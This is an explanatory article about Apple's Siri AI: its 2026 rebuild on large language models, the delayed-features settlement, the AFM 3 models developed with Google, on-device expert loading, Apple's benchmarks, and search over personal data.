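# Apple's Siri AI and its competition with ChatGPT and other assistants

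## How Siri came to be rebuilt as a rival to ChatGPT

Siri AI is the version of Siri, Apple's voice assistant, that Apple rebuilt on large language models and began releasing to the public in September 2026. It comes with iOS 27 for the iPhone and the matching operating systems for the iPad, Mac, Apple Watch and Vision Pro headset. It can write answers to open questions using information from the web, find things in a user's old messages, mail or photos, and perform actions inside apps. Apple groups it with its other AI features under the name Apple Intelligence. Reporters often describe Siri AI as Apple's answer to ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI released in November 2022, but Apple did not make that comparison when it introduced the product.

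### From commands to conversation

The old Siri, which arrived on the iPhone in 2011, turned the user's speech into text and matched it to one of the request types that Apple's engineers had prepared, such as setting a timer or calling a contact. It then picked out the details, such as "ten minutes" or "Mum", and carried out the request. This worked well for timers, but a request that fitted none of the prepared types tended to end in a list of web links. A second question that depended on the first often failed because the software kept little information from one request to the next.

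A language model, by contrast, is a program that computes which piece of text is likely to come next after any given text. Its developers train it on an enormous body of writing. The training software compares the model's predictions with what the writers actually wrote, then adjusts numbers inside the model, called parameters, to make its predictions slightly more accurate. A large model has billions of parameters. To answer a question, the model produces one piece of text, adds it to the text so far, and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. Because it generates answers this way, without a list of request types prepared in advance, it can respond to almost any request, but it can also produce fluent answers that are false.

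A chatbot uses a language model to hold a conversation. It sends the model each new message together with the earlier ones, so the model can interpret a follow-up such as "and what about Sunday?" An agent goes further by using tools to carry out tasks with several steps. The model picks a step, the software runs it (for example, a web search or an operation in an app), and the model uses the result to pick the next step. These categories overlap. Siri AI still takes commands, but it also holds conversations and can act inside apps.

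An assistant's model can run on the user's phone, tablet or computer, or on a server. An on-device model works without a connection and sends no data elsewhere, but its parameters have to fit in the device's memory. A model with 10 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills 10 gigabytes, more than many phones have in total. A model on a server can be far larger, but the request and any personal material sent with it must leave the device. Siri AI uses both kinds of model. Apple developed them in collaboration with Google and runs the server part through Private Cloud Compute, a system it designed so that nobody can read or keep the requests.

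### The promise of 2024 and what it cost

In June 2024, at its Worldwide Developers Conference (WWDC), Apple first showed a Siri that could use personal data. It then advertised the new features with the iPhone 16, which went on sale that September. In March 2025 Apple announced that the features would be late and withdrew the advertisements. *Delayed Siri Features Settlement* (Tsai, 2026), a post on a Mac developer's blog, quotes a MacRumors report that the advertisements had been running for several months by then. The same month, Apple moved responsibility for Siri from John Giannandrea, its head of AI, to Mike Rockwell, who had led the development of the Vision Pro.

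Under Rockwell, Apple started the project over. By September 2025, MacRumors (2025) was reporting that Apple had dropped its original plan in favor of a second architecture that sped up the move to large language models. The site expected the new Siri in early 2026, probably with iOS 26.4 in March. In February 2026, Tsai noted that the release had been delayed again.

Apple gave its own explanation in June 2026, in a session for journalists after the WWDC keynote. Rockwell said that Apple "tore [Siri] to the ground, rebuilt it from the ground up" (Christoffel, 2026, *Apple explains why Siri's major iOS 27 overhaul took so long*, 9to5Mac). This agrees with what MacRumors had written the previous autumn, and it is a fair account of how Apple spent the time after March 2025. It does less to explain why Apple spent the autumn of 2024 advertising features that depended on a design it would soon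 discard.

Twenty-seven months passed between the first demonstration and the first public release. The Keyword, a technology news site, put the gap between promise and delivery at 15 months, but that is the time from March 2025, when Apple admitted the delay, to the new announcement in June 2026.

iPhone buyers had meanwhile filed a class action, *Landsheft v. Apple*, alleging that Apple had sold them phones by advertising features that did not yet exist. Apple agreed to pay $250 million but admitted no wrongdoing. It agreed to settle in December 2025, and the full terms became public in the first week of May 2026 (The Washington Times, 2026), so reports differ on the settlement's date. A lawyer for the buyers, quoted by his firm Cotchett, Pitre & McCarthy, called the sum "one of the largest in a false advertising case", and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) ranked it among the biggest settlements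 Apple has ever made.

The $250 million fund looks smaller when divided by phone. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that about 37 million phones qualify, including every iPhone 16 model, the iPhone 15 Pro and the 15 Pro Max, if sold in the United States from June 10, 2024 through March 29, 2025. Owners can expect at least $25 per device, and up to $95 if few people claim. The payment depends heavily on how many people claim, because at $25 each the fund covers 10 million devices, or 27% of those eligible. Lawyers' fees come out first. The blogger Manton Reece, whom Tsai quotes, guessed that they would take a quarter of the total, which would leave enough for about 7.5 million devices, or one in five. Tsai thought $25 was poor consolation for anyone who had paid more than $800 for a phone because of features that never shipped.

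The settlement is not yet final. MacDailyNews' *$250 million Siri delay settlement approved* (July 24, 2026) referred only to a judge's preliminary approval. The claims website went live in September, with a deadline of December 21, 2026, according to AppleInsider's *Claim your $25 in Apple's $250 million settlement over delayed Siri features* (2026). Final approval was still pending when AARP published *How to Claim Up to $95 From Apple's $250 Million Settlement*. The deal settles only this lawsuit and leaves others over Siri open, as The Next Web pointed out.

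### The releases of 2026

Apple announced Siri AI at WWDC on June 8, 2026, and opened it to developers the same day. The public beta, a test version that anyone with a suitable device can install, followed on July 13. Some accounts give July 14, but Hall (2026), in *iOS 27 public beta is here with Siri AI*, and Shanklin (2026), in *Public betas for iOS 27, macOS 27 and more Apple platforms*, both covered the release on the 13th. The later date probably comes from next-day reports such as Thurrott's *Apple Releases First Public Beta for iOS 27, macOS 27, and More*, which describes the software as released "yesterday". Testers who installed the beta also had to join a waitlist to get Siri AI.

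The general release came on September 14, with iOS 27. Apple (2026) still labelled Siri AI a beta and offered it only in English. It also kept the waitlist, so people who installed the update did not necessarily get the new assistant. iOS 27 runs on the iPhone 11 and newer, but Siri AI needs at least an iPhone 15 Pro, according to MacRumors' *Reminder* (2026).

On October 26 Apple released iOS 27.2 and its companion updates, which added French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish to Siri AI. *Siri AI Adds Languages* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces Apple's statement, in which the company also promises Traditional Chinese, Norwegian, Turkish and Vietnamese by the end of the year. MacRumors reported that the same update let Siri AI recall earlier conversations, so a user can ask about a restaurant it recommended some time ago. After the summer's announcements, Apple was still not offering Siri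 AI on iPhones in the European Union, and in June it had ruled out a launch in China until it had worked through the regulatory requirements there.

### What a user sees

The most visible addition is a Siri app that looks like a chatbot's. Users can start a conversation or return to an old one, and iCloud, Apple's online storage service, copies the history between devices, so a conversation begun on a Mac can continue on an iPhone. In its June announcement, Apple (2026) also described a new way to reach Siri on an iPhone without opening the app. The user swipes down from the Dynamic Island, the black cut-out at the top of the screen, and types or speaks. Saying "Hey Siri" and pressing the side button still work. On the iPad and Mac, Siri AI is built into Spotlight, the system's search box, and Mac users can control-click an image, a file or some text to ask about it. Siri AI also works through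 the Apple Watch, AirPods and CarPlay, Apple's system for car screens.

Users can turn almost any Siri AI answer into a conversation by asking follow-up questions. Apple's examples of a first question are simple, such as when the next solar eclipse is and the best place to watch it, or when a musician is next playing nearby. In other examples, Siri AI searches the user's own material for a restaurant that a friend recommended in a message, the confirmation number in an old hotel email, or photos from a recent trip with family. Siri AI can also use what is on the screen. Someone who gets a text about a potluck dinner can discuss what to bring and then save a recipe to the Notes app.

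The camera has a Siri mode, in which the user points the phone at something and taps the shutter button to get information about it or a related action. It can give nutritional information for a plate of food, or help split a restaurant bill with friends through Apple Cash, a payment service available only in the United States. By the September release Apple had added another example, turning a card or ticket into a pass in the Wallet app. Apple calls the wider ability to ask about images Visual Intelligence. It is part of taking a screenshot on an iPad and has a keyboard shortcut on a Mac, and Vision Pro users only have to look at what they are asking about.

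Siri AI can also draft an email or message from a user's description, or revise existing text as the user asks. In Mail and Messages, the draft can match how the user normally writes to the recipient, for example using short bullet points for a manager who usually gets them. Proofreading runs automatically as the user types, including in most third-party apps. Newer devices with more memory get a few extra features that depend on Apple's strongest on-device model, including more expressive voices with adjustable pace, and dictation that adds punctuation and formatting as the user speaks.

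### Who said that Siri AI targets ChatGPT

Neither Apple's June announcement of Siri AI nor *WWDC26* (2026), its overview of everything it presented that day, mentions ChatGPT or any other competing assistant. Craig Federighi, who runs software engineering at Apple, described a "dramatically more capable and conversational assistant" that would help people find information and get things done. Apple compared Siri with other assistants only implicitly, claiming in the announcement that it "remains the world's most private digital assistant" and promising "your most helpful and trusted AI assistant" on its product page.

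Reporters were comparing the new Siri to rival chatbots well before June. In September 2025, MacRumors explained the new design by reference to OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. In April 2026, eWeek's *iOS 27 Siri App* described an app, codenamed "Campos", that would work much like the chatbots Apple "has long struggled to compete with". These accounts drew partly on reporting from inside Apple. According to TechRepublic's *Apple's New Siri With ChatGPT-Like Features Could Be Coming Soon*, Mark Gurman of Bloomberg had found that Apple was dropping its earlier objection to a dedicated app for talking to an AI. TechRepublic linked the change to the growth of ChatGPT and similar chatbots.

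After the keynote, press coverage made the comparison explicit. Bloomberg's *Apple’s AI Reboot Sets Stage for New Devices After Shaky Start* (2026) fairly cautiously described Apple as making the case that it could compete in AI after years of snags. A day later, *Apple joins AI race with updated Siri* (Weber, 2026), a short item in The Week, presented the new Siri as Apple's response to "OpenAI's ChatGPT and other rivals".

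The claim is an inference by the press, though a sound one. Apple had resisted building a chatbot app and then built one, with open-ended answers, follow-up questions and a saved history, all of which ChatGPT had made familiar. It is harder to infer that Apple was trying to build a better chatbot than ChatGPT. In *Apple spent years rebuilding Siri*, an opinion piece for Tom's Guide, Caswell (2026) suggests that Apple has finally fixed Siri, but that the repair may be "too little too late" because ChatGPT and autonomous agents have changed what people want from an assistant.

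In a second June statement from Apple, Federighi said that truly helpful AI must be "deeply integrated into the products" that people "rely on every day" and "grounded in personal context". He did not list the strength of the underlying model, and a company whose main product is a chatbot would struggle to meet either requirement. His account suggests that Apple is betting on its devices and the personal data they hold. Siri AI comes with the operating system on hardware that people already own, and Apple counts about 2.5 billion active devices, although many of them are too old to run it. Siri can also draw on the messages, mail, photos and calendars on those devices, which ChatGPT cannot reach by default.

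Apple has not called its plan a bet, and neither of its June 8 releases gave a number of devices, so both the term and the emphasis on that number come from outside the company. The plan's two parts can also fail separately. People with Siri AI one swipe away may still open ChatGPT out of habit or because its answers are better. Access to ten years of someone's email is of little use if the assistant finds the wrong hotel.

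## The language models inside Siri AI and Google's part in them

Apple turned to Google for help in building the language models behind Siri AI. The assistant runs on the third generation of Apple Foundation Models (AFM 3), a family of five models that Apple describes as "custom-built in collaboration with Google". Apple has published sizes only for the two that run on the device.

| Model | Parameters | Where it runs | What it does |
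|---|---|---|---|
| AFM 3 Core | 3 billion | On the device | Everyday text tasks |
| AFM 3 Core Advanced | 20 billion, with 1 to 4 billion active | On newer devices with more memory | Expressive voices, dictation, text and images |
| AFM 3 Cloud | Undisclosed | Apple's own chips in Private Cloud Compute | Most requests too heavy for the device |
| ADM 3 Cloud (Image) | Undisclosed | Apple's own chips in Private Cloud Compute | Creating and editing images |
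| AFM 3 Cloud Pro | Undisclosed | Nvidia chips in Google's cloud | Complex reasoning and tasks that need several tools |

Software called the system orchestrator chooses among the language models. It bases the choice on how complex a request is and how much personal context it needs, according to MacRumors' *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant*, a report on Apple's press session after the June keynote.

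AFM 3 Core is a dense model, which means it uses all its parameters to produce every token (a word or part of a word). A sparse model uses only some of its parameters for each token. The usual sparse design is the mixture of experts, in which engineers divide much of the model into blocks called experts, and a small router inside the model picks a few of them for each token. The model can then hold more knowledge without more calculation per token.

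AFM 3 Cloud uses a version of this design that Apple introduced a year earlier and described in *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025). It splits the model into several smaller "tracks" that run in parallel and exchange results only occasionally, so the server's chips spend less time waiting for one another. Apple says its 2026 changes made training more stable and improved the model's recall of the material it is given. AFM 3 Core Advanced, which runs on the device, departs further from Apple's earlier designs.

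### Keeping 20 billion parameters in storage

A phone has a small amount of fast working memory (12 GB on recent high-end iPhones) and much more flash storage, which is slower and holds apps, photos and files. Even a mixture-of-experts model normally has to fit entirely in working memory, because the router may select any expert for the next token.

Apple keeps the whole of Core Advanced in flash storage and copies over only what a request needs. The process has four steps:

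1. A small dense block reads the prompt and picks a set of experts.
2. The software copies those experts into working memory, next to a large group of "shared experts" that stay there for every request. Together they form an ordinary dense model of 1 to 4 billion parameters.
3. This temporary model writes the answer, token by token.
4. At intervals, the dense block picks again, and the software swaps in any experts that are newly needed.

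Apple fixes the number of active parameters in advance for each kind of task. For example, the new voices and dictation use 1 billion. When a harder request follows an easy one, the software can add to the experts already in memory instead of starting over.

Only some of the devices that run Siri AI get this model. Krause, in *Apple Foundation Modelle*, a June report for the German site ComputerBase, wrote that it requires at least an iPhone 17 Pro or selected iPads and Macs. *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices*, an explainer from the education company DeepLearning.AI, adds the iPhone Air. The iPhone 15 Pro and 16 therefore run Siri AI without its most unusual component.

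### Choosing the parameters to suit the prompt

*Instruction-Following Pruning for Large Language Models* (Hou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) described the technique behind Core Advanced a year before Apple and Google announced their deal. Most of the research team worked at Apple. Pruning means removing parts of a trained model to reduce the computation it needs. Engineers usually remove a fixed set of parts permanently, which can leave a model that handles some tasks well and others badly. The method in the paper removes parts temporarily and chooses them according to the prompt.

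Most of a language model's parameters sit in its feed-forward blocks, one in each layer. Such a block takes the numbers X that represent the text, multiplies them by a table of parameters W₁, applies a simple function σ, and multiplies the result by a second table W₂:

FFN(X) = σ(XW₁)W₂

The intermediate result, σ(XW₁), contains one number for each "unit" of the block. The new method multiplies these numbers by a mask m, which has one entry per unit:

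FFN(X, m) = (σ(XW₁) ⊙ m)W₂

The sign ⊙ stands for multiplying entry by entry. If a unit's entry in m is zero, the unit adds nothing to the output, so the software can leave out that unit's column in W₁ and its row in W₂ without changing the output.

A separate language model with 302 million parameters produces the mask. It scores every unit in every layer based on the prompt, and the software keeps the highest-scoring units. The largest model that the researchers describe in detail had 9 billion parameters and 24,576 units in each of its 56 layers. For each prompt, the method kept 6,656 units per layer, or 27%, which left about 3 billion parameters in use.

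The researchers trained the selector and the main model together. They first cut ordinary text into chunks and used each chunk to choose the units for predicting the next one, then trained on several million instructions with answers. In a test with a 6-billion-parameter model, leaving out the first stage lowered the score on school mathematics problems from 61.3 to 50.9.

Hou and colleagues then compared the pruned model with an ordinary 3-billion-parameter model trained on nearly twice as much text, and with the full 9-billion-parameter model. The last column below, calculated from their scores, shows the share of the gap between the small and large models that pruning closed.

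| Test | Ordinary 3B | 9B pruned to 3B | Full 9B | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning the use of tools | 25.2 | 45.4 | 46.5 | 95% |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 31.8 | 36.7 | 37.3 | 89% |
| Programming, average of three tests | 34.3 | 42.0 | 44.2 | 78% |
| Multiple-choice knowledge (MMLU) | 61.8 | 65.5 | 67.8 | 62% |
| Open-ended requests (AlpacaEval 2.0) | 27.3 | 31.3 | 38.6 | 35% |
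| Harder open-ended requests (Arena-Hard) | 15.8 | 18.6 | 24.8 | 31% |

The gains are largest on tasks that need a specific skill. On open-ended requests, like those people bring to a chatbot, the pruned model performed more like the small model than the large one. This is a mixed result for Siri AI, because planning tool use is similar to what an assistant does when it acts inside apps, but a phone model built this way may still give thin answers to general questions.

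The researchers also found that, in the first layer, the selector kept nearly the same units for every prompt. In later layers, its choice depended on the subject. Mathematics and physics questions shared many units, while history and law questions used others. A good part of the model is useful for nearly everything, which probably explains why Apple gave Core Advanced so many shared experts. Choosing units once for a whole type of task also worked almost as well as choosing them for each question. With one fixed instruction per test, the programming average fell only from 42.0 to 40.6, and the MATH score did not fall at all. Software can therefore reuse the same experts across similar requests with little loss of quality.

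The speed test in the paper is less conclusive for phones, because the researchers ran it on a graphics card. Given a 4,000-token prompt, the pruned model took 5.58 seconds to generate four 100-token answers, about the same as the ordinary small model. A mixture of experts with a similar number of active parameters took 28.43 seconds, about five times as long, because it had to read different experts for every token. The pruned model took only 0.11 seconds to choose and load its units, but a phone has to fetch them from flash storage, which is far slower.

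The shipped model, Core Advanced, also differs from the one in the paper. It has more than twice as many parameters, selects whole experts instead of single units, and repeats the selection while generating an answer. The scores above support the idea behind Core Advanced but were not measured on the model itself.

### Why once per prompt is bearable

A rough calculation shows why the timing of the choice matters. It assumes, for round numbers, that each parameter takes 4 bits, or half a byte, a common level of compression on phones, and that flash storage delivers 2 GB per second.

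The whole model then takes up 10 GB. A phone with 12 GB of working memory could not hold it, because the operating system and open apps need most of that memory. The active part takes between 0.5 GB (1 billion parameters) and 2 GB (4 billion). Loading 2 GB takes one second, so the answer starts a second later if the software loads the parameters only once. Loading a new set for every token would make an answer of 200 tokens, or about 150 words, take more than three minutes.

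Three minutes is the worst case, because neighboring tokens often need some of the same experts and software can keep recent ones in memory. *Paging the Experts* (2026) describes a program called Routide that runs an ordinary public mixture-of-experts model from an iPhone's storage, so a phone can load experts token by token. Apple's design avoids most of this loading from storage.

Core Advanced actually seems to use fewer than 4 bits per parameter. Simon (2026), in *Exploring Apple's On-Device Model*, studied it on a MacBook Pro in October without opening the model's files, by recording the Mac's storage reads, memory use and power use. The file that holds all 20 billion parameters was 4.95 GB, or about 2 bits per parameter. Apple says it simulated the later rounding during training so that the models learned to work with coarse values. It had also used 2-bit compression on the device in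 2025.

The Next Web's *Apple's real AI story isn't Siri* called the model far too big for an iPhone's memory. At 2 bits, the model would fit into 12 GB if the file on the phone is as small as the one on the Mac. The argument for flash storage would then be that the model would otherwise occupy about 40% of the memory all day, and the phone would have to keep closing other apps to make room.

Simon also found that the Mac picked experts again about every 32 tokens. Under the same assumed flash speed, a 200-token answer would need one load at the start and six more along the way. At 2 bits, each load of 4 billion parameters takes half a second, so loading would take at most 3.5 seconds in total, compared with 100 seconds if every token required a load. The actual time should be lower, since the shared experts don't need to be reloaded.

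Two seconds after a long request, Apple's software was using 2.0 GiB of memory (a GiB is slightly more than a GB), while an open model of the same class, run in the usual way, was using about 15 GiB. A separate process with two small safety models accounted for 0.7 GiB of Apple's total. Judging by their names, these models screen the text and images in a request. The main process also contained a "draft" model of about 9 MiB. A draft model predicts a few tokens ahead, and the main model checks the predictions together, which is faster than producing the tokens one at a time.

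The Mac's Neural Engine, the part of its chip that Apple built for this kind of calculation, drew about 4 watts. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey from August, states that no mixture-of-experts design was yet practical within a mobile device's limits of roughly 10 watts and 8 GB of memory. Simon's figures suggest that Apple has met those limits, although a large laptop constrains a chip less than a phone does.

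### How Apple scored its own models

In June, Apple published test results for the models used at the start of the beta. Its own employees compared answers to the same prompt from a new model and its 2025 predecessor, and said which they preferred, if either. They judged whether each answer followed the instructions and was true, and how well it was presented.

On text prompts, graders preferred AFM 3 Core 45.6% of the time and the older on-device model 23.3%, with no preference in the remaining 31.1%. They favored AFM 3 Cloud by a wider margin, 64.7% to 8.7% for the old server model. When graders had a preference, they chose the new on-device model about two times in three and the new server model nearly nine times in ten. Apple says the server model's gain held in all its language groups.

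Apple says AFM 3 Core won "more than 61 percent" of comparisons on questions about images, counting only those in which graders preferred one answer. The matching figure for text is 66%, so the model improved less on images. AFM 3 Cloud won 37.8% of the image comparisons and lost 9.6%, so graders saw no difference in more than half.

Cloud Pro has no predecessor, so Apple compared it with AFM 3 Cloud. Overall satisfaction with its answers was roughly 10% higher for text and 14% higher for images, and the model gained 14% in mathematics. These are relative gains given without the underlying scores, so a 10% rise could mean from 50 to 55 or from 80 to 88.

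Apple published only speech results for Core Advanced, one for voices and one for dictation, both with 1 billion active parameters. Listeners rated the new voices 4.15 on a five-point scale, against 3.87 for Siri's existing voices. For conversational text, such as a message read aloud, the difference was larger, at 4.24 against 3.82. Apple considers a difference of 0.1 highly noticeable. In dictation, graders preferred the new system's overall quality 44.7% of the time and the old one's 17.6%. They also preferred the new system on six narrower points, including punctuation and the handling of "ums" and false starts. Apple gave no score for Core Advanced on text, so its page offers no evidence on whether the model, with 20 billion parameters in storage, writes better answers than AFM 3 Core, which has 3 billion.

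All these comparisons are with Apple's own older products. The results show that Siri's models improved a good deal in a year, but not how they compare with GPT, Claude or Gemini. Apple also did not report the number of prompts and graders, so outsiders cannot tell how much of a small difference is due to chance.

Apple was more open in 2025, when it compared its models with other companies' (Apple, 2025) and then published a full technical report on July 17, about five weeks after that year's conference. The Decoder's *Apple's new AI benchmarks show its models still lag behind leaders* noted that the on-device model narrowly beat Qwen-2.5-3B, an open model of similar size, and came close to two slightly larger ones, but concluded that Apple's technology still trailed the competition.

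In June 2026 Apple promised another technical report, with benchmarks, for "later this summer", but it does not seem to have appeared by early December. Apple would have had good reason to publish results that matched the leaders', so its models may have scored lower. The delay may also have a harmless explanation, such as models that kept changing during the beta.

### What outsiders have measured

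Few independent tests of the models themselves exist, and they cover only the on-device ones. Simon gave Core Advanced and three open models the same 20 math problems. Apple's model came last, though it used about a third of the energy of the best open model. In its developer guide, Apple advises against using the on-device model for basic math, code or logical reasoning.

*fmbench · Apple Foundation Models*, a small public test suite with 52 cases, supports the same conclusion but doesn't identify which on-device model it ran. The model chose the right tool in all 14 tool-choice cases and extracted details from text with 97% accuracy. It wrote 54 tokens per second, enough for a 150-word answer in about four seconds. Of five arithmetic problems, it got two right and two wrong, and Apple's safety filter blocked one about mugs.

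The on-device model can also handle only a limited amount of text at once, at least when apps call it. An Apple engineer puts the limit at 4K tokens in *On-device model capabilities, limits, and versioning*, Apple's question-and-answer page for developers. Another contributor explains that the prompt and the answer together must fit within this limit, which is about 3,000 English words, and that the limit on the server is eight times as high. A long email thread can exceed the on-device limit.

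The on-device model is good at sorting, extracting information and passing requests to the right tool, and weak at reasoning. This suits the first stage of an assistant, but for questions where people would compare it with ChatGPT, Siri AI needs the server models, where Google's role is largest.

### What Google supplied

Apple and Google announced a "multi-year collaboration" in a joint statement on January 12, 2026. The next generation of Apple Foundation Models would be "based on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology" (Google, 2026). After an evaluation, Apple had concluded that Google's technology offered the most capable foundation for its own models. Apple Intelligence would still run on Apple's devices and Private Cloud Compute.

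The statement does not give a price. Press reports have put Apple's payment at about $1 billion a year and the Gemini model's size at 1.2 trillion parameters, but neither figure is official. A model of that size would be 60 times as large as Core Advanced and would take up 600 GB at 4 bits per parameter, so it could only run on servers. If one of Apple's five models is that large, Cloud Pro is the most likely, but Apple has not said so. A payment of $1 billion a year would be 40 cents for each of the 2.5 billion active devices.

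In June, Apple gave more details of what it got for the money. It trained the models on cloud TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs and rents out. Amar Subramanya, Apple's vice president for AI, said that Apple had trained four of the five models on proprietary data and then "refined" them "using outputs from Gemini frontier models", MacRumors reported. Engineers call this distillation. In a common form, the smaller model learns to match the larger model's probabilities for each next token, which provide more information than the correct answer alone.

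Subramanya left Cloud Pro out of the description of the training and said only that the model's quality was "similar to Gemini frontier models". Cloud Pro runs on Nvidia chips in Google's data centers, with protections that Apple says keep Google from reading the requests.

At the same session, Federighi said, "The amount of the Google Assistant we use is none." He listed what Apple does not use: the Gemini app, its code on the phone, the models that Google offers its own customers, and the systems through which Google delivers them. Siri AI does not rely on Google Search either. For current events, it uses a service that Apple has been building for several years.

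### Gemini inside, or Apple's own models

The press has described the result in two ways, sometimes on the same site. On the day of the keynote, MacRumors' *Apple Reveals New AI Architecture Built Around Google Gemini Models* presented Google's models as the core of the system. After hearing Federighi and Subramanya, MacRumors called Google's contribution "distillation-based, not a wholesale adoption of Gemini". The wording was MacRumors' own summary, but *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices* later quoted it as Subramanya's.

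Federighi's list covers products and delivery. It rules out Siri requests going to Google's chatbot, which worried many of Apple's customers, but leaves open whether Apple started from parameters that Google had trained. Apple would not need those parameters to distill from Gemini's outputs, but the January statement used the phrase "based on" Gemini models, which is strong wording if Google supplied only example answers. Apple has also written that all five models "shared a common initial foundation" before they specialized, without saying who trained that foundation.

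Outside evidence comes from Core Advanced's vocabulary, the fixed list of tokens that a language model can read and write. Simon found that it is the same 262,144-entry vocabulary used by Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google. Apple could have kept its own vocabulary if it had only collected Gemini's written answers. Sharing one makes sense if Apple's models learned from Google's probabilities token by token, because both companies' models must then divide text in the same way. It would also make sense if Apple's models began as copies of a Google model. The shared vocabulary therefore points to close technical cooperation but isn't enough to distinguish between these two possibilities.

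Apple's own research produced the design of Core Advanced, and Apple fitted four of the models to its own chips and runs them on its own hardware. "Apple's own models" is the better description of how they work and who operates them, but it is misleading about where their ability comes from. By Apple's own account, the models learned from Gemini, and its earlier models, built without that help, had trailed the leaders. Google has a larger part in Cloud Pro, since it hosts the model and Apple measures the model against Google's best systems.

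### Depending on a competitor

Google makes Android, the main rival to the iPhone's operating system, and offers Gemini as an assistant on Apple's own devices. If Google withdrew, the harm it could do would depend on the model. The two on-device models would keep working on every phone that has them, and AFM 3 Cloud would keep running on Apple's servers. Apple would have to host Cloud Pro elsewhere. That should be easier because Cloud Pro runs on Nvidia chips, which other cloud companies also rent out, rather than on Google's own TPUs.

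Building the next generation of models without Google would be harder. Apple would have to find another teacher model or train a comparable one alone, which it had not managed by 2025, and it would also need other chips for training. Even while the agreement lasts, Apple is likely to stay behind Google, since a model trained to imitate another seldom outperforms it on all tasks. Google can also put a new Gemini model into its own app as soon as it is ready, while Apple must first distill it, then compress and test the result.

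Apple seems to have judged this acceptable, and the reported price helps explain why. If $1 billion a year buys models close to the best, a company with Apple's income can afford them, and its 2.5 billion devices are an advantage that no one can rent. But the deal also suggests that Apple's devices and data could not make up for a weak model, or it would have shipped Siri AI on its own. Apple's strategy works only while someone is willing to sell it a strong model, and the joint statement gives neither an end date nor terms for renewal.

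## How Siri AI finds answers in a user's personal data

A language model contains no information about a user's hotel bookings, so Siri AI has to find the right email and add its text to the prompt. It can't add every message because a phone may hold tens of thousands of them, and Apple's on-device model can take in only about 3,000 words at once. If the search returns the wrong email, even an excellent model will give the wrong answer.

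In one of Apple's examples, a user asks Siri AI for a hotel confirmation number. Apple has explained many of the steps behind such a request in its developer sessions and support documents, but not all of them. Outsiders have to infer some steps from a similar search tool that Apple gives to app developers.

### What the device prepares in advance

Before the user asks anything, the device builds the Spotlight index, a searchable catalog of its files, messages, photos, contacts and other content. The simplest kind of index works like the one at the back of a book, listing each word along with the items that contain it. This kind of index is fast to search but matches only exact words, so a search for "confirmation number" would miss an email from the hotel that says "booking reference" instead.

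Apple therefore adds a "semantic index", which matches text by meaning. Search systems usually do this with embeddings, long lists of numbers that a small model computes from text. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, so the software can compute the numbers for a question and return the items whose numbers are closest. Apple has said little about its method, but an error message that a developer posted in *Core Spotlight Semantic Search*, a thread on Apple's forum, contains the phrase "text embedding generation".

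Apple's documentation dates search by meaning inside iPhone apps to June 2024. A year later, the developer in that thread was getting identical results with the feature on and off in a test version of iOS 26. In June 2026 Apple announced that it had rebuilt the search software behind Spotlight, Photos and Mail (MacRumors, *Apple Rebuilds Search Infrastructure Across Platforms*, 2026).

Each device builds its own index. Apple's *If searching your Mac returns unexpected results* says this index "never leaves your device", even to reach the user's other devices. The search box on iCloud.com also leaves the index in place, connecting the browser to it on one of the user's devices. Apple's security documentation says the user must first approve the connection on that device.

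### How long indexing takes

Because the index is local, the phone has to do all the indexing itself. Apple said in August that this can take hours or even days, depending on how much data the device holds, according to MacRumors' *Apple Explains Why Spotlight Indexing Can Take Days After an Update* (2026). Indexing goes faster when the device is idle, charging and online. Being online helps because the device may first have to download email or other data, according to the Apple document quoted in 9to5Mac's *Apple says these three things can speed up the new Spotlight indexing*.

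Some early testers waited longer for indexing to finish than Apple's wording suggests. In June, a Wired tester wrote in *Siri AI Hands On* that an iPhone had taken "a little over a week". MacTrast's *iPhone Still Indexing After Installing iOS 27* (2026) showed how to see the exact percentage by connecting the phone to a Mac, and found one iPhone only half finished after a week. In *Apple Intelligence and Spotlight Stuck at 85-90%*, a user of the third developer beta reported that indexing had stopped progressing on a phone. 9to5Mac reported that others finished quickly, and one of its readers suspected that large mail archives caused the long waits.

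These were all test versions. iOS 26.6 also began preparing the index before iOS 27 came out, so ordinary users who upgraded in September probably waited less. Once the index is complete, adding new items is much faster. But people are most likely to try out a new assistant in the first few days, when it may not yet be able to find their older emails.

### From a question to a search

When the user asks for the hotel number, the system orchestrator must determine that the answer is in the user's own data, not on the web. Scientific American's *Apple's new Siri can run your digital life. The catch is privacy* describes the orchestrator as a layer that coordinates data among the semantic index, the screen and the tools that act inside apps. In a developer question-and-answer session held by Apple (2026), an engineer said that a large language model processes all the input. Users can therefore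 phrase a request freely.

Apple has not said which of its models does this first reading or how the orchestrator resolves ambiguous requests. For example, "When is the game?" could refer to a child's match in the calendar or to tonight's broadcast.

The best available guide to the search itself is the tool that Apple presented in *LLM search using Core Spotlight* (2026), a session from its June conference. It lets a language model search the content that an app has added to the index. Applied to the hotel question, it would work like this:

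1. The model determines that it needs the user's data and calls the search tool.
2. The model generates a query, which can combine meaning with exact conditions such as dates, people or places. Here it might ask for emails about a hotel booking from the past three months.
3. Spotlight runs the query on the device and returns a description of the results.
4. The model uses that description to write an answer, or runs another search first.

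Siri AI probably does something similar, but Apple offers the tool for use inside other apps and has not said that Siri relies on it.

To help the tool interpret words like "my" and "me", an app can give it the user's names and email addresses, which the tool can match to a particular sender or recipient. Without this information, the model might confuse the user's booking with one that a friend forwarded.

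Some questions also need arithmetic. In Apple's example, a hiking app user asks how many trails they have hiked this year and how many miles they averaged each month. A model that had to read every entry could exceed its context window or miscount. The tool can instead use Spotlight to find the completed hikes, group them by month and compute the averages, so the model only has to report the result.

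### What the model gets to read

After the search finds the email, the model still needs the email's text to get the number. Spotlight stores text that apps add to the index as what Apple calls a "highly-compact representation", which software can search but cannot turn back into readable text. The developer tool therefore asks the app for the complete item. Siri AI may get the hotel's email from the Mail app in the same way. Apple has not said whether the model then receives the whole email or only a passage, or how many search results it receives.

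A normal booking email would fit within the on-device model's limit, but a long exchange about changed dates might not. The software would then have to shorten the exchange or use a server model, which has a higher limit.

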